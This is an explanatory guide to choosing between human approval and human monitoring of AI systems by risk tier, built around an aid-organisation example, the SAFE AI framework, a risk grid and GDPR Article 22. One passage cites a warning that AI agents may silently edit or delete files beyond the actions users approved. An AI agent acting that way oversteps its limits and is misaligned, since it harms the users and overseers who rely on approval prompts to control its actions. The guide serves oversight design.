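# Choosing between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop review for AI systems by risk tier

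## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop review: what each one is

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to draft letters, score applications or steer machines usually have a person oversee the output in one of two main ways. Under human-in-the-loop review, or approval, a person must act before an output can take effect. Under human-on-the-loop review, or monitoring, outputs take effect by default while a person watches and can stop, change or reverse them. An output takes effect when it changes something for somebody or in the world, such as when a message is sent, a payment stops or a brake engages.

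An aid organisation might use an AI tool to draft replies to people who write in asking for food, cash or shelter. In an office with human-in-the-loop review, a caseworker reads each draft before sending it. In an office with human-on-the-loop review, the tool sends its own replies while a caseworker monitors them and can halt the queue. The two offices may have the same model, equally good staff and identical drafts, but a mistake made while the caseworker is at lunch affects them differently. If the tool wrongly tells a family that they do not qualify for help, the family in the second office will have read the refusal before the caseworker returns. In the first office, the wrong reply waits in a queue, but so do all the correct ones, including one to somebody who needed an answer that morning.

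### A gate and a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the two kinds of review by cause and effect. A person is in the loop if the decision process can never produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output when nobody interferes, but the person could prevent, modify or override that output.

Human-on-the-loop review requires that the human be able to intervene, and some arrangements described as monitoring may not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, describes a German air-defence gun, the NBS Mantis, whose operator "only has to monitor" as it detects and engages targets. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator could also override the gun. If not, the operator was not a human on the loop.

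A monitor who reads a reply, finds nothing wrong and leaves it alone makes no causal difference to it, because it would have gone out anyway. Baum and Laux do not think the monitoring was pointless, since the monitor would have stopped a defective reply. When a monitor does stop a reply, the monitor is necessary to that outcome, as an approver would be. The two roles differ in how they affect all the other replies, which would need an approver's consent to go out but need no action from a monitor.

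An older scale, published in 2000 by the engineering psychologists Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, places these two arrangements one step apart. It ranks automation by how much authority the machine holds. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change in kind, because the human's silence stops the action at level 5 but lets it proceed at level 6. On a quiet day the aid office might not notice the difference, since a caseworker who reads every draft within ten minutes will get the same results with an approval button as with a ten-minute veto. On a day with three times the usual post, drafts that need approval pile up, whereas under the veto some replies go out unread.

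None of this measures how well the person does the job. Somebody who clicks "approve" on every draft without reading it is still in the loop. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for a person who is systematically prepared to monitor consciously, and in a position to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They class this as a demanding form of monitoring and read the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act the same way. On their account, an approver is a working part of the process, and approving alone does not count as overseeing it. This is stricter than ordinary usage, but it reflects a practical worry that a caseworker whose task is to get the letters out has a reason to approve them. If one person has to hold both roles, they suggest that somebody independent should review the overall pattern of decisions, or that the software should show the approver where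 their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

They also ask whether the reviewer forms a judgement independently of the system or through it. Among reviewers in the loop, a judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case could have reached the same view without the score, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only because software draws them could not have reached theirs without the software. Monitors differ in the same way. An operator watching warehouse robots on a dashboard can judge them from outside, whereas a clinician who has spent years with an intensive-care warning system may have learned to recognise deteriorating patients by the system's criteria. That would make the clinician's review less useful, because a check is most useful when it does not share the errors of the thing it checks. A caseworker who has read several thousand drafts might likewise come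 to apply the tool's criteria for who qualifies, under either kind of review.

### Three forms of monitoring

Monitoring covers arrangements that share little except the default, which is that the system's decision stands unless a person intervenes. Baum and Laux distinguish them by when the person can act.

In live (synchronous) monitoring, somebody follows the system in real time and can intervene at once, like the caseworker with the halt button.

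In periodic (asynchronous) monitoring, a supervisor reads yesterday's log or audits a week of replies, then adjusts the tool or has it retrained. These changes affect only future replies. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight in less critical tasks, classifies its own setting as periodic monitoring. The researchers expect such work to become more common, because a delay between output and review makes it easier to scale oversight to more autonomous systems. A periodic reviewer can often correct an individual case too, such as by restoring a payment or writing to a family again, but how much this helps depends on whether the harm can still be undone. A second letter does little for a family that has already gone without food because of the first.

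The third form is a set of limits fixed in advance (anticipatory). Before the tool runs, somebody decides, for example, that it must never issue a refusal, or that it may quote only the amounts on an approved list. Nobody has to watch as replies go out. Baum and Laux count this as monitoring only if the limits govern a live process in a particular setting and the person can inspect the results and revise the limits. A choice that nobody can revisit counts as design instead. They think limits may stay workable for AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, when those actions are too fast and numerous for the other two forms.

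Limits alone hardly seem to count as review, since nobody looks at any particular output. They work best alongside one of the other forms. Of the three, only live monitoring lets a person change what happens to a single output before it takes effect. An organisation that says "staff monitor the system" could mean any of them, and how well the family in the example is protected depends on which one it means.

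### Borderline cases

Most unclear arrangements can be classified by asking what happens to the output if nobody does anything. The table applies that test to the aid office.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker must sign off each reply | The reply stays unsent | Approval |
| Each reply leaves after ten minutes unless someone stops it (a veto window) | The reply goes out | Monitoring |
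| The day's replies wait until a supervisor releases the batch | The whole batch stays unsent | Approval, with the batch as the unit |
| The day's replies leave at five o'clock unless a supervisor pulls some out | The batch goes out | Monitoring |
| A supervisor reads one sent reply in twenty | Every reply has already gone out | Periodic monitoring |
| The tool holds one reply in twenty for a caseworker and sends the rest | The held replies stay, the others go out | Approval for the held replies only |

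Baum and Laux are not quite consistent about batch review. They count a mandatory sign-off as a gate, and therefore as approval, however routine it has become. Yet they classify decisions "released only after batch review" as live monitoring with a delay, because a person can still intervene before the outputs take effect. That is also true of every approval process, so it cannot distinguish the two kinds. Under their own definitions, a batch that cannot leave without the supervisor's release is better classified as approval, because the release is a gate.

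Human-in-the-loop review may involve little actual examination. A supervisor who reads ten replies out of two hundred and then releases them all has approved every reply only in the sense that none went out until the supervisor released it. The office can truthfully claim that a person approves each reply before it goes out, but someone relying on that claim would want to know how many replies the supervisor read.

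Sampling raises a different difficulty, because the term specifies how many outputs a person reviews but not when. If the sample comes from replies already sent, the review is periodic monitoring, and its findings can improve later replies. If the tool holds the sampled replies back, a person must approve those before they are sent, and the rest get whatever other review the office has arranged, which may be none. Similarly, a tool that sends routine replies automatically and holds doubtful ones for a caseworker requires approval only for the replies it flags as doubtful, so any mistake it does not flag is sent without approval.

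### One system, several decisions

Baum and Laux use a car to show that both kinds of review can exist in one product. The driver confirms each lane change, which is approval. The car picks its own route around traffic, and the driver can overrule it, which is live monitoring. The car also brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, although the driver may be able to set the sensitivity beforehand. The driver has a different role in each of these functions, so whether the car has a human in the loop depends on the function.

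The aid tool divides up in the same way. It might sort incoming messages by urgency, draft replies, send them, update the case record and close the file. The organisation could let the tool send acknowledgements of receipt without anyone reading them first, and hold every refusal for a caseworker. The sorting step is easy to overlook, but if a message marked "low priority" waits three weeks for an answer, the sorting has affected the person who wrote it. Nobody approved that sorting, even in an office where a caseworker approves every reply. So the organisation has to choose between approval and monitoring for each decision, and give each decision its own risk tier, the level assigned to a use according to how much harm an error could do.

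Whether a person is in the loop depends largely on where one draws the boundary of the process. The training card *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, produced in collaboration with the UK defence laboratory Dstl, illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then flies to a set volume of space, finds the target with its own radar and calculates the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the boundary is around the launch, but nobody is if it is around the missile's flight.

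A product's label does not settle which kind of review applies, because the same equipment can run either way. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", able to fly a whole mission under supervision. But its chief executive explained in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each potential target, which is human-in-the-loop review. Conversely, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report describes a South Korean sentry robot that could not fire without a human command but that also had, according to an engineering journal, an automatic mode. In both cases the kind of review depends on settings and operating rules, which an organisation can change without buying new equipment.

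The division between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop review can fall within a single task when an AI agent needs approval for some actions but not others. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that ask users for permission during operation, but also warns that agents may silently edit or delete files. A user who has approved a dozen prompts may feel in control of the whole task, even though approval covers only the actions for which the agent has to ask.

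### Where the terms came from, and why people use them differently

The idea of monitoring a machine that works by itself goes back to what engineers call supervisory control. Engineers could not yet build fully autonomous machines for demanding environments, so they proposed that people assign tasks to machines and then watch over them. "Human in the loop" has several origins, which causes some of the confusion about the term. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three: in aviation the human is there to prevent unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply responses from which the model can learn. Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists apply the phrase both to a person who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The labeller does not review decisions,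 and the manager is a monitor if the recommendation stands unless they object.

The clearest early definitions came from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2012, Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop) and those that fire without any human input (out of the loop). It also quoted a US Air Force forecast that humans would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop. But it classed a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to be effective. It considered existing defences against incoming rockets and shells automatic, short of fully autonomous, but reported doubts about their supervision too. According to one expert it cited, the operator of one such US system had half a second to override it.

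Governments have not kept to these definitions. Human Rights Watch (2013) read a US directive of November 2012 as requiring, for the time being, a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The updated directive, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commentary in War on the Rocks says it deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". In 2026, NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, described new targeting doctrine under which AI would initiate actions "with human monitoring". In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true if "critical" is defined narrowly enough. The doctrine also uses "in the loop" for systems in which a human initiates the action,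 which differs from approving an action that a machine proposes.

Researchers also disagree about the terms. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) describe users as in the loop when they have complete control to start or stop the automation, and on the loop when they control only its planning. Most other writers use "monitoring" to mean the power to stop a running system.

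*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by how much the person can contribute to the result. It uses a model from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute, in which a machine pauses to consult an outside source, here the human. A consultation counts as real only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and halting the machine does not count as an output. In trivial monitoring, no consultation is real, so the person can only let the machine proceed or stop it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, there is exactly one real consultation and the answer to it is the output, as when the planner offers several routes to choose from. Involved interaction has more than one real consultation, possibly without limit, as when driver and planner work out the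 journey together.

Under this scheme, a caseworker who can only send or discard a finished draft is a monitor. For Baum and Laux, the same caseworker is an approver, because no reply goes out until the caseworker sends it. Their distinction is the right one if the concern is that harm will reach someone before any person has acted. The first scheme is useful once an organisation has chosen approval, because a caseworker who can rewrite a draft can contribute more than one who can only send or discard it.

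The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command as ways to achieve proper oversight. Their definitions, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, are looser than Baum and Laux's. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle, which the guidelines consider in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This definition covers both requiring a person's approval for each decision and letting a person veto it, so it doesn't distinguish between the two. Human-on-the-loop means that a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system's operation. Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it in a given situation. It is compatible with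 either kind of review. In the aid organisation, the person in command is whoever can decide that the tool may answer questions about opening hours but must not handle claims for cash.

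## Sorting a use into a risk tier and finding the review it calls for

Someone who lets an aid office's tool answer questions about opening hours but not handle claims for cash is already sorting uses by risk. Several published schemes turn that judgement into a procedure in which the organisation puts a use into a tier, then looks up the review for that tier. SAFE AI is one such scheme for humanitarian organisations. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a grid for any sector and try it out on banking, education and health care. Governments also sort uses, for example through Canada's impact levels and the EU's categories of high-risk use.

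SAFE AI and the grid largely agree about harmless uses and dangerous ones. But each supports more than one answer for the uses in between, where an organisation most needs help.

### The three tiers of SAFE AI

The CDAC Network, an alliance that works on trustworthy information in crises, developed SAFE AI (the Standards and Assurance Framework for Ethical AI) with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. The UK government funded the work. The framework is voluntary and creates no legal obligations. Version 1.1 came out in May 2026 in two volumes. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) defines the tiers and explains how to choose one. The companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), gives advice on what review each tier needs. The download page, *SAFE AI Framework*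 (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues), now lists version 1.2 of both, so an organisation that adopts the scheme should check its tiers against the newer text.

| Tier | What kind of use belongs there | Main advice on review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, baseline | Mostly internal; outputs are advice and easy to reverse; no direct influence on decisions about people | Recommended, not mandatory |
| 2, enhanced | Outputs shape priorities, targeting or operations, though people keep oversight | Human-on-the-loop |
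| 3, high-risk | Outputs directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information; the system faces the community or runs automatically at scale; errors are costly | Strict human-in-the-loop |

The rest of the work also grows with the tier. McElhinney and colleagues expect the whole process to take one or two days for a Tier 1 use and one or two weeks for a Tier 2 use. A Tier 3 use needs continuing attention and probably outside specialists.

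To choose a tier, a team considers five things: how much the system influences decisions about people, whether it is community-facing or internal, what harm its content could do, how serious the consequences of an error or data leak would be, and how sensitive the setting is (a conflict zone, for example, is highly sensitive). There is no scoring formula, so two teams could weigh the same facts differently. When the tier is in doubt, the rule is to choose the higher one. The same technology can belong in the lowest tier for one use and the highest for another. Translating a report for a colleague is usually low-risk, but live translation that medics rely on to triage patients is high-risk because a mistranslation can lead to a death.

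Teams will be tempted to claim Tier 1 because it involves the least work, so the guidance contains several checks against this. Internal use alone does not qualify a system for Tier 1. Tier 1 teams fill in a short record called the lean Transparency Card, which includes a question on whether the system faces the community or affects access to assistance, protection or information. Answering yes rules out Tier 1. If the system handles personal data, the team must reconsider the tier. The card also lists six red lines, including whether the system could exclude some groups in ways that nobody can detect and correct, and whether affected people would lack a way to challenge a decision. Answering "potentially" has the same effect as answering yes.

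The tier descriptions could mislead a team because they define a tier partly by its review, although the tier is supposed to determine the review. According to McElhinney and colleagues, people retain oversight in Tier 2 uses, whereas in Tier 3 uses the organisation may act on the output without human oversight. A team could argue that its system for choosing aid recipients belongs in Tier 2 because a caseworker looks over the results, and then conclude from Tier 2 that the caseworker need only monitor. The team can avoid this circular reasoning by grading the use as if nobody were reviewing it, and choosing the review afterwards.

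Some uses should not go ahead in any tier. McElhinney and colleagues tell organisations to redesign, pause or stop a use if it has a problem they cannot put right, such as affected people having no route to redress or donor pressure being the main reason for using AI. Adding a reviewer of either kind would not make such a use acceptable.

### Where SAFE AI's advice on review conflicts

The advice in the table comes from rows on unreliable information, one part of a long list of risks. Rows on other risks also contain instructions about review, and these do not always match.

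At Tier 1, the row on unreliable information makes human oversight "recommended but not mandatory". The AI, explicitly including AI agents, may act by itself, and its output may reach the end user unchecked. However, the row on autonomy requires a person to review all Tier 1 outputs before anybody acts on them, and forbids deploying an agent without escalating to a Tier 2 or Tier 3 review. The row on legal and reputational harm also requires human review before publication.

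Counting the end user as the reviewer resolves part of this conflict. A summary can go straight to the colleague who asked for it, provided that the colleague checks it before relying on it, because it has no effect until somebody uses it. The conflict remains for agents. When an agent sends an update to partners, the update takes effect without anyone checking it first. One row permits this at Tier 1 and the other prohibits it. Since the general rule is to take the higher tier when unsure, following the prohibition seems safer.

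Tier 2 is harder to interpret. McElhinney and colleagues mainly advise a human-on-the-loop design there, but they also write that agents must not take consequential actions without "a human-on-the-loop review step". If the action cannot go ahead until someone has carried out that step, the step is approval by Baum and Laux's causal definition, even though it is labelled "on-the-loop". The label could seriously mislead an engineer who knows that "on the loop" means monitoring. They might build a veto window, when the sentence requires the action to wait for a person.

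Two other passages also favour approval over monitoring for Tier 2. The tools volume states that Tier 1 guidance applies at every tier, and the Tier 2 row on autonomy repeats this. Taken literally, Tier 2 would inherit the Tier 1 requirement to review all outputs before anybody acts on them, which would leave no room for monitoring, though probably nobody intended this. The second passage is clearly deliberate. In the framework volume, McElhinney and colleagues set a rule based on the cost of error. If the cost is low and the use is internal, staff may act on outputs with spot checks or sample reviews. If the cost is "anything other than low", a human expert must treat each output as a recommendation and evaluate it. Probably few systems that influence who gets help first have a low cost of error, so most Tier 2 uses would need approval under this rule.

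The strict passages mostly concern outputs that are consequential or where an error would be serious. A workable reading of Tier 2 is therefore monitoring for routine outputs and approval for consequential ones, although neither volume states this explicitly or defines "consequential". For agents, McElhinney and colleagues require defined boundaries between actions the system may take autonomously and actions that need human authorisation. An organisation could similarly list which outputs need approval for any Tier 2 system, but it would have to do so before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep the list short.

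Even Tier 3 allows some messages to go out without a person approving each one. An automatic acknowledgement that a family's message has arrived goes to the community, so it cannot be Tier 1, and the description of Tier 3 includes "community-facing". Under strict human-in-the-loop review, a caseworker would have to approve every acknowledgement. The Tier 3 guidance avoids this by letting chatbots handle low-risk topics such as office hours and recommending fixed, expert-checked text for more sensitive ones. A person approves the fixed text once, in advance, but the software still chooses which text to send, so a family that asks about an appeal could receive the page on registration without anyone having reviewed that choice.

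### A grid of influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić treat risk as arising from the use of an AI system to answer a particular question, not from the system itself. They grade each use on two dimensions. Model influence is the weight the output carries compared with other evidence, such as expert judgement, operational data or test results. Decision consequence is the potential impact of a wrong decision based on the output. It covers how severe the harm could be, how probable it is, and how likely somebody is to notice the error before the harm occurs.

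They adapted the resulting grid from a 2018 engineering standard for judging whether computer models of medical devices are credible enough to rely on.

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

The kind of review then depends on the risk level. At the lowest level, the system runs by itself under continuous monitoring. At medium and medium-high risk, a person validates or approves outputs before they take effect. At high risk, Kandikatla and Radeljić prescribe human-in-command, where people keep primary authority over the decision and the AI serves only as decision support.

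In their student example, a university uses a model to predict which students are likely to drop out. The predictions are central to its decisions about tutoring and career advice, so influence is high. A wrong prediction could stigmatise or demotivate a student, or steer them towards an unsuitable career, which is a medium consequence. High influence and medium consequence give medium-high risk, which calls for approval. A counsellor therefore reviews each risk profile and talks to the student before the university acts on it.

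Kandikatla and Radeljić assign credit decisions to two different kinds of review. They write that credit approval typically requires human-in-the-loop review when explaining how risk levels match reviews, but they choose human-in-command in their worked case on bank loans, where influence and consequence are both high. The difference matters less when choosing between approval and monitoring, because the loan officer in the worked case must still approve or override each recommendation before a loan decision takes effect. Under human-in-command, the officer also controls when and how the bank uses the system, and can suspend it on finding systematic bias. The term is narrower here than in the EU's 2019 guidelines, where it can be combined with either approval or monitoring.

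The ambiguity about medium risk is more serious because it affects which type of review to choose. Approval covers "medium to medium-high" risk, but monitoring covers "low- to medium-risk applications", so a medium use appears to fall under both. The worked case on hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequence, which is low-medium on the grid, but its risk is given as "Low to Medium". If "low to medium" also means low-medium in the monitoring rule, monitoring stops at low-medium and every medium use needs approval.

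If medium risk always calls for approval, an organisation could never merely monitor a system whose output decides the matter, however trivial, because every cell in the top row of the grid is medium or above. Yet monitored systems work by deciding the matter unless somebody objects. The appointments case avoids this problem only because Kandikatla and Radeljić generously grade the software's influence as medium. The software books the appointments largely by itself, which looks like high influence by the paper's own definition. They call it medium because the system makes no safety-critical decisions, but that is a fact about consequence, which the grid already counts in its other dimension.

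It seems better to accept that "medium" covers different situations. A use can be medium because the output decides something unimportant, such as the time of a routine appointment, or because it contributes a little to something grave, such as one opinion among several on a patient's treatment. Monitoring is reasonable for the appointment, since an error does little harm and somebody can rebook. A clinician should approve the treatment decision, as would happen in most hospitals anyway. An organisation that uses the grid should record both grades, because the combined level doesn't show which situation applies.

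Another weakness of Kandikatla and Radeljić's grid is that it measures only the harm from a wrong output, so it misses the harm from a correct output that arrives too late. The five factors in SAFE AI have the same limitation. For example, Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person's confirmation or strict human command for some manoeuvres by self-driving cars, including collision avoidance. The consequence is certainly high, but emergency braking is also Baum and Laux's example of an action too fast for anyone to intervene in, and a car that waited for confirmation would hit the obstacle. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge elsewhere that human review causes delay and that delay can matter in a medical emergency, but they do not build this into the grid. Both schemes will therefore recommend human approval most firmly in some of the cases where waiting is most dangerous.

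There is also little evidence for either scheme's mapping. The grid's three cases are illustrations based on existing literature, and the paper does not test whether organisations that follow the grid make fewer harmful mistakes. SAFE AI is based on consultation and on fieldwork in a refugee camp in Kenya, but its developers have left performance thresholds and a library of tested case studies to a later phase. Both schemes are best used to organise a judgement that somebody still has to make and defend.

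### Three uses, graded by both schemes

Suppose the aid organisation has three AI systems. One summarises internal reports for staff, another ranks districts by probable need so that survey teams know where to go first, and the third scores households to decide who receives cash aid. McElhinney and colleagues give summarising internal notes as an example of a use that needs lighter governance. The grades for the other two systems are judgements made by applying the published criteria.

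| Use | SAFE AI | Influence and consequence | Review that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising internal reports | Tier 1 | Low, low: low risk | Optional (SAFE AI); monitoring (grid) |
| Ranking districts for a needs survey | Tier 2 | Medium, medium: medium risk | Monitoring, with approval of consequential actions (SAFE AI); probably approval (grid) |
| Deciding who receives cash aid | Tier 3 | High, high: high risk | Approval (both) |

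The summaries are low-risk only while their influence is low and their contents are harmless. Their influence is low because the reader knows the subject and can open the original report. If staff stop opening the originals, the summary becomes their only evidence and its influence is high, which moves the use to medium risk even though the software hasn't changed. A report on water pumps is harmless, but one with the names and locations of people seeking protection would fail the personal-data check on the lean card. The schemes differ slightly at this level, because SAFE AI allows a use to go without review, while the lightest option on the grid is continuous supervision. Occasionally comparing summaries with the originals would fit the intent of both, and would meet SAFE AI's requirement that even low-stakes outputs get some spot check or sample review.

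The ranking falls in the disputed middle of both schemes. It shapes priorities, which is almost the definition of Tier 2. A ranking based on rainfall and satellite images might use no community data, which the tools volume lists as a feature of that tier. That would not move the ranking down to Tier 1, because the framework volume says only that Tier 2 uses "may" involve such data.

On the grid, influence is medium as long as managers also listen to field staff and local partners. The consequence is harder to grade. A survey delivers no food, so a month's delay may do little harm. But if the model wrongly puts a district in great need near the bottom, no team visits it and no survey data reveal the mistake. The difficulty of noticing such errors is a reason to grade the consequence as medium even if the immediate harm looks small. If the organisation gives no help to districts it has not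 surveyed, the ranking directly affects access to assistance, and the use would fall in Tier 3 under SAFE AI's rule for doubtful cases.

Nobody can choose a review for the ranking until they have settled what "taking effect" means for it. If a manager reads the list and then sends out the teams, the manager is already a human gate between the ranking and its effect. If the list goes straight into the scheduling software and the teams leave on Monday unless somebody objects, the manager is a monitor. The two arrangements could easily look identical in a policy document that mentions "management oversight of the ranking".

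Cash aid is the clearest of the three. The output directly affects whether a family can buy food, and most families will have no other evidence to offer. Both schemes require a person to make the decision and treat the score as advice. Human-in-command would also give somebody the power to suspend the scoring. The organisation would still need approval if caseworkers treated the score as a minor factor, because low influence and high consequence give medium risk, of the kind in which the stakes are grave. Approval also doesn't settle whether the organisation should score households at all. A model that might exclude some group in ways that nobody could notice crosses one of SAFE AI's red lines, and a caseworker who sees only individual files would struggle to detect such a pattern.

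### How reuse raises the tier

All three grades describe what people do with the output, which can change while the model stays the same. Suppose an analyst finds that the ranking model works faster on AI summaries than on full field reports, and connects the two systems. The summaries were low-risk (Tier 1) because a reader could check them against the originals. Now they feed a Tier 2 decision and no one reads them first, so if a summary omits a flood, the flood will be missing from the ranking too.

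Some months later the budget falls. A programme manager who must choose ten districts for cash aid remembers the organisation's ranking of districts by need and takes the top ten. Families in the eleventh district lose their chance of cash because of a list made to plan a survey. On the grid, the consequence has risen from medium to high, so the risk rises from medium to medium-high. If the manager consults only the ranking, influence is also high and the use is in the top cell. In SAFE AI's terms, the use has moved from Tier 2 to Tier 3. The survey would also have revealed some of the model's errors, and that chance to correct them is lost if the manager allocates the money directly from the ranking.

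Nobody in this story launched a new AI system, and so nobody had an obvious occasion to carry out an assessment. McElhinney and colleagues try to create such occasions with a list of events that should lead a team to reconsider the tier:

- The supplier or the organisation updates the model or system.
- Data sources, providers or governance arrangements change.
- Suppliers, or the other companies on which they depend, change materially.
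- Staff scale up the outputs, automate them or reuse them beyond their original scope.
- The setting becomes more sensitive.
- Performance declines, new kinds of failure appear, or people raise complaints or concerns about safety.

Connecting the summaries to the model and borrowing the ranking for cash aid both count as reuse. The tools volume adds a much longer list of triggers, grouped into technical, socio-technical and humanitarian. Several concern the reviewers, such as staff developing workarounds or losing confidence in the system, or the departure of the people who knew it and had the authority to stop it. A team that justified monitoring by the monitor's experience needs to reassess that decision when that person leaves.

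Even when no trigger occurs, high-volume or community-facing systems in Tiers 2 and 3 need a formal reassessment at least every three months, and low-volume internal Tier 1 systems need one at least every six. For generative systems and agents, McElhinney and colleagues also want a person to read through outputs and action logs every month, whatever the tier. A trigger overrides this timetable, so the manager who wants to use the ranking for cash should not wait for the quarterly review. The new tier applies from the first family the list excludes.

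A list of triggers works only if somebody notices the event and tells a person who can act on it. McElhinney and colleagues observe that frontline staff, community engagement officers or affected people usually notice the socio-technical and humanitarian triggers first. Reuse is especially easy to miss, because the person who reuses an output often doesn't know what its makers intended. The full Transparency Card has a field where the team states what the system is for and what it will not be used for. This statement would be more useful on the output itself. The programme manager would have seen it at the right moment if the top of the ranking had read "for scheduling surveys only, not for allocating aid".

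### The order of work

The team starts by sorting the use into a risk tier because this requires describing what the output is, who acts on it and what happens if it is wrong. The team should assess each decision separately, before counting any reviewer as a safeguard. This gives it a provisional tier and kind of review.

The next step is to check whether a law, a sector's rules or a respected recommendation rules out monitoring for that use. Even low-tier uses need this check, because a legal category depends on what the law lists, not on how an organisation has graded its own system. A voluntary scheme such as SAFE AI cannot override the law. If a binding rule requires a person to decide before the output takes effect, the use needs human-in-the-loop review, and the remaining work is to make that approval a good one.

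Only the remaining uses require the organisation to compare the harm and cost of the two kinds of review, including the harm from delay that both schemes omit. The result can differ between uses in the same tier. A quarterly ranking of districts can wait a day for a manager's signature, so approval has almost no downside. If the same model re-sorts the survey teams' visits every hour as roads flood and reopen, requiring a manager to approve each change would hold up the teams all day, and monitoring with a few firm limits may well protect more people.

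## What the law requires of human review in any field

Three sets of general rules in the EU and the UK affect the choice between approval and monitoring. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that machines make about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out how people must be able to oversee high-risk systems. The UK had the same Article 22 until February 2026, when it adopted more permissive rules. None of these provisions uses the terms "in the loop" or "on the loop", so organisations have to work out which kind of review would comply.

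### Decisions about people under GDPR Article 22

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Court of Justice of the EU treats this right as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects.

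For the aid organisation, refusing cash to a family would almost certainly be significant, because the family may then be unable to buy food. Telling the family the office's opening hours would not be significant. A ranking of districts for a needs survey falls outside the article because it isn't a decision about any particular person.

Article 22 doesn't mention monitoring, but the word "solely" limits when monitoring is enough. If the tool refuses a claim and the refusal goes out by default, no person took part in that decision, even if a caseworker was watching the queue. Monitoring alone is therefore unlawful for such decisions unless an exception applies. The position is less certain if a caseworker reads every refusal during a veto window and deliberately lets it stand, because the caseworker has then arguably taken part in the decision. That does not hold for any refusal the caseworker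 did not reach in time, and the organisation would need records to show which ones those were.

An organisation may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An aid organisation can seldom rely on consent, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and a family that needs food can hardly refuse. A solely automated decision may be based on sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or religion, only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards.

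An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. This intervention happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it, so it is not approval. A family could have a caseworker reconsider a refusal, but the refusal would already have taken effect. The family would also have to know that a machine had made the decision.

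In November 2025 the European Commission proposed redrafting Article 22 so that organisations could use the contract exception more easily, a proposal separate from its changes to the AI Act. The EDPB (2026), the joint board of EU data protection authorities, published an opinion on the proposal in February 2026. Anyone planning to rely on the exception should check whether the change has become law.

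### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having a machine produce only a score, which a person then turns into a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and argued that its clients made the actual decisions. But according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

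The Court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise people would have had no effective protection, because the article would not have applied to the agency, which only calculated scores, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it didn't know.

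The Court did not specify how often decisions must follow the score before a company "draws strongly" on it. An aid organisation whose caseworkers agree with nearly every score should be worried, although high agreement may also mean the scores are good. Its position would be stronger if it could show that caseworkers looked at other evidence and sometimes reached a different answer.

Baum and Laux accept that their causal definitions cannot settle whether a score legally counts as a decision. Even if a caseworker must sign each refusal in a cash programme, a court might find that the score was itself the decision. *SCHUFA* concerned commercial contracts, so applying it to humanitarian aid is an inference, but the Court's worry about organisations splitting a decision in two to avoid the article seems just as relevant to aid.

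### High-risk systems under the AI Act

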